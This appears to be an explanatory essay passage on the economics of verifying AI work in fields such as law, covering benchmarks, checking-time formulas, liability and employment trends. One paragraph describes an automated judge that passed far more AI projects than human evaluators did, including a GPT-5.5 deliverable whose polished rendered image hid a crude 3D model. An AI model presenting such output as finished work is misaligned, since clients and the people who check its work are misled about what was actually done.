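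The result also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the firm loses 1,000 hours to an error but the employee loses only 50. Counting both checking time and losses from errors, the employee loses an average of 42.5 hours with a full check and 28.5 with a partial one. The employee would choose the partial check, which leaves the firm 328 hours worse off on average. Huang and colleagues show in a formal model that workers can over-delegate like this without misjudging anything. Small differences in how well people check can make them switch abruptly from checking AI output to accepting it unread. In the model, AI makes people who check well more valuable to their employers and some of the others less valuable.

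Penalties can bring the employee's interests closer to the firm's. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because sanctions have made skipping the check worse for them than doing it, though some still skip it. People who review contracts usually face no such penalty. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the temptation to skip checking will grow, because automation keeps getting cheaper while experts who can check its output remain scarce.

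### People make mistakes too

A fair test compares models with what professionals actually do. In an early comparison, the legal software company Onit had models, junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers look for issues in ten procurement contracts (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024, *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*). A version of GPT-4 and the outsourced reviewers tied for the top F-score, at 0.87. The researchers estimated that using models cut the cost by 99.97%, which presumably leaves out any time spent checking the models' work.

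The answer key was the majority view of a group of senior lawyers. But on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, agreement among them was only 0.72, the lowest of the three human groups. Because the senior lawyers disagreed, some of the "errors" that the models and junior staff made may have been defensible readings, and it is hard to insist that a model reach the right answer every time.

Professionals may be more likely than models to show when they are in doubt, but they don't always do so. A junior lawyer who can't make sense of clause 18 might ask someone or leave a note in the margin, while a model may give a wrong date in the same tone as a right one. But in the LegalBenchmarks.ai drafting study, the lawyers included no warnings in any of their high-risk drafts. Onit's outsourced reviewers agreed with one another perfectly, so when one differed from the answer key, they all did, and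 a client who asked another of them for a second opinion would have got the same answer.

### Rising scores and hidden errors

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the Remote Labor Index to track how often AI can complete whole freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good, by the standard of what a reasonable client would accept.

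The best system scored 2.5% when the index was new. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain may come from a better test setup. The newer models had more software and a separate AI critic that sent work back for revision, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $30 for the original systems. But Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do now.

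The index is only a rough guide to contract work, because it covers fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and leaves out jobs that require direct contact with the client. It does suggest that long tasks aren't necessarily safer from automation, since the models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones.

Models have similarly made progress on office work without replacing the people who do it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and applied the standards they expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard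 for an employee.

If scores keep rising at this rate, the gap may close soon. A common worry is that the remaining errors will be the hardest to notice, and the freelance projects offer some support for it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match the human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it passed far more projects than the evaluators did (17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8). One GPT-5.5 project included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the actual 3D model was crude. The human evaluators caught this, but they had to open the model and look at its geometry to do so.

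Even so, errors that are harder to find don't always outweigh a lower error rate. In Lijo's model of checking, the chance of overlooking an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking. The best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \,\ln\!\left(\frac{q\,(c-R)}{\kappa}\right)$$

where q is the share of drafts that contain an error, κ is the average time it takes to find one, R is the time to repair it, and c is the cost if it survives. If the result is negative, checking isn't worth the time.

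Suppose an old model makes an error in 10% of drafts, and finding one takes 5 minutes on average. A new model makes an error in only 1%, but finding one takes 15 minutes. Repairing an error takes 10 minutes in both cases. With these invented figures, the formula gives the following results.

| Cost of a surviving error | Model | Best checking time (minutes) | Drafts with a surviving error (%) | Total cost per draft (minutes) |
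|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Old | 12 | 0.85 | 18 |
| 10 hours | New | 0 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 100 hours | Old | 24 | 0.08 | 30 |
| 100 hours | New | 21 | 0.25 | 36 |

The new model is clearly better when an error wastes 10 hours, even though slightly more errors get through. If an error wastes 100 hours, the new model is worse despite making a tenth as many mistakes, because those mistakes take so long to find. Better scores could therefore lead to models replacing professionals in routine work well before high-stakes work.

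### Trusting too much

Applying these formulas requires knowing how often the model is wrong. Lijo tested what happens when a checker underestimates this error rate, using an AI reviewer on AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. With the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When Lijo gave it a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may not behave like this reviewer, but a firm that believes its vendor's accuracy claims could easily underestimate the error rate too.

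Skipping the check also looks efficient. In Lijo's example, two analysts receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six minutes, missing both errors. A manager who sees only the timesheets will prefer the second analyst.

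Advertised speeds have the same problem. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, its comparison of models with professionals, described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the research paper puts the speedup for GPT-5 at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. Lijo calculates that review alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if the model never made a mistake. This complicates Amodei's prediction that jobs will disappear as automation nears 100%. Once a model does all the drafting, most of the remaining work is review, so the job disappears only if someone decides to stop reviewing the output.

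A firm needs a long track record before it can safely stop checking a model's drafts. Lijo calculates that if an error wastes ten hours and takes five minutes to find, a firm would need 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worth the time. The audits have to cover the same kind of task, and the count presumably starts again when the developer replaces the model.

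### Who can supply the correction?

An expert's objection can lead a model to correct a wrong answer, especially if the objection includes the right one, as Tran's trivia tests showed. Experts who can supply the right answer can still benefit from the tool, because recognising a mistake often takes much less time than doing the whole job. A lawyer who remembers that clause 1 defines "Termination Date" can correct the 1 March answer in a minute and still save an hour on the rest of the agreement. The tool helps less when the lawyer would have to read the whole agreement to notice the mistake.

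A layperson usually can't supply the correction and may not look for one. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal advice, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked a Reddit community to assess the advice before they acted on it. Most didn't mention any check, though some may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit aren't typical of everyone with a legal problem. Still, the study concludes that people often acted on advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them.

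For many of these people, the realistic alternative to a model is no lawyer, so the model wouldn't be replacing a professional. Applying the delegation rule then means comparing the model's errors with those they would make alone, and even an imperfect model might well do better.

### What has happened to jobs

The forecasts of mass unemployment haven't come true so far. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and as of May, seven showed no evidence that it is. But unemployment is an imprecise measure of AI's effect on jobs, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone.

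The Stanford researchers found that employment trends in an occupation were correlated with how much its workers used AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they used it to support their own work. We would expect this if automation reduces the need for staff, but a correlation can't prove that it does.

The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London's past* (2026) reports that job postings for corporate lawyers in the City of London have fallen from the hundreds to double digits, along with those for software developers and management consultants. A weak economy could cause a similar fall, and a drop in postings doesn't show how many lawyers have lost their jobs. Angelo cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which US employers attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025. Angelo also cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in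 which lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on tasks such as document review, with only marginal gains in productivity.

More companies now tell S&P Global that AI has reduced their number of employees than that it has increased it. The difference was 5 percentage points over the past year, and companies expected a difference of 2 points for 2026. Large firms increasingly expected to lose staff, while small and medium-sized firms still expected to add them.

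The jobs that remain may also be changing. O'Connor cites a PwC analysis of a billion job advertisements, which found that employers increasingly wanted management, strategy and teamwork skills from entry-level staff in roles exposed to AI. That is awkward for junior professionals, who have traditionally learned such skills by doing routine work first. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. None of these figures covers structural engineers or auditors separately, or shows whether law firms are billing fewer hours.

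The effects are modest partly because people don't yet use much of what models can do. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. But people made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large potential savings. Apart from limits such as physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems, both common in firms that handle confidential client documents. If those obstacles explain the low use, the effect on jobs could come quickly once firms find a way around them.

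Economists at Anthropic modelled three scenarios for US white-collar unemployment in 2030, according to The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026). The rate would be 2.9%, 4.5% or 17.9%, depending on how capable AI becomes and how fast businesses adopt it. In the most extreme scenario, workers' share of economic output would fall from about 60% to 45%. These scenarios are not forecasts, and their wide range shows how uncertain the outcome is.

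### Who answers for the work?

Lawyers can't hand their responsibility to a model. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out what an American lawyer may do when checking a tool's output is expensive:

- turn down the task
- do it without the tool
- use the tool only for parts that the lawyer can verify
- check everything, even if that means redoing the work
- check what is practical and accept the remaining risk

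The last option is the partial check from the acquisition example, which may leave the lawyer liable for any errors it misses. Lawyers aren't allowed to rely on the tool without review, and courts have taken the same position on filings. A lawyer also can't easily claim to have been surprised by a false answer. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that AI falsehoods are a foreseeable risk, and lists guidance from the American Bar Association and four states that tells lawyers to understand a tool's limits before using it for clients.

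These duties apply to lawyers, not their clients. A company can have a model review a supply contract without involving a lawyer, but then it bears the cost of any mistake. A client who hires a lawyer can hold the lawyer responsible for the review, and the lawyer's insurance will often cover a loss caused by careless advice. A model could replace that part of the service only if a software company or an insurer agreed to pay for its mistakes.

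To set a price, an insurer would need the same numbers as the delegation rule, and for contract review nobody has good estimates of how many errors remain after a professional's check. The insurer would also face a risk that it doesn't face when insuring individual lawyers. If a widely used model misreads a common type of clause, it may do so for thousands of customers, and they could all make a claim in the same year.
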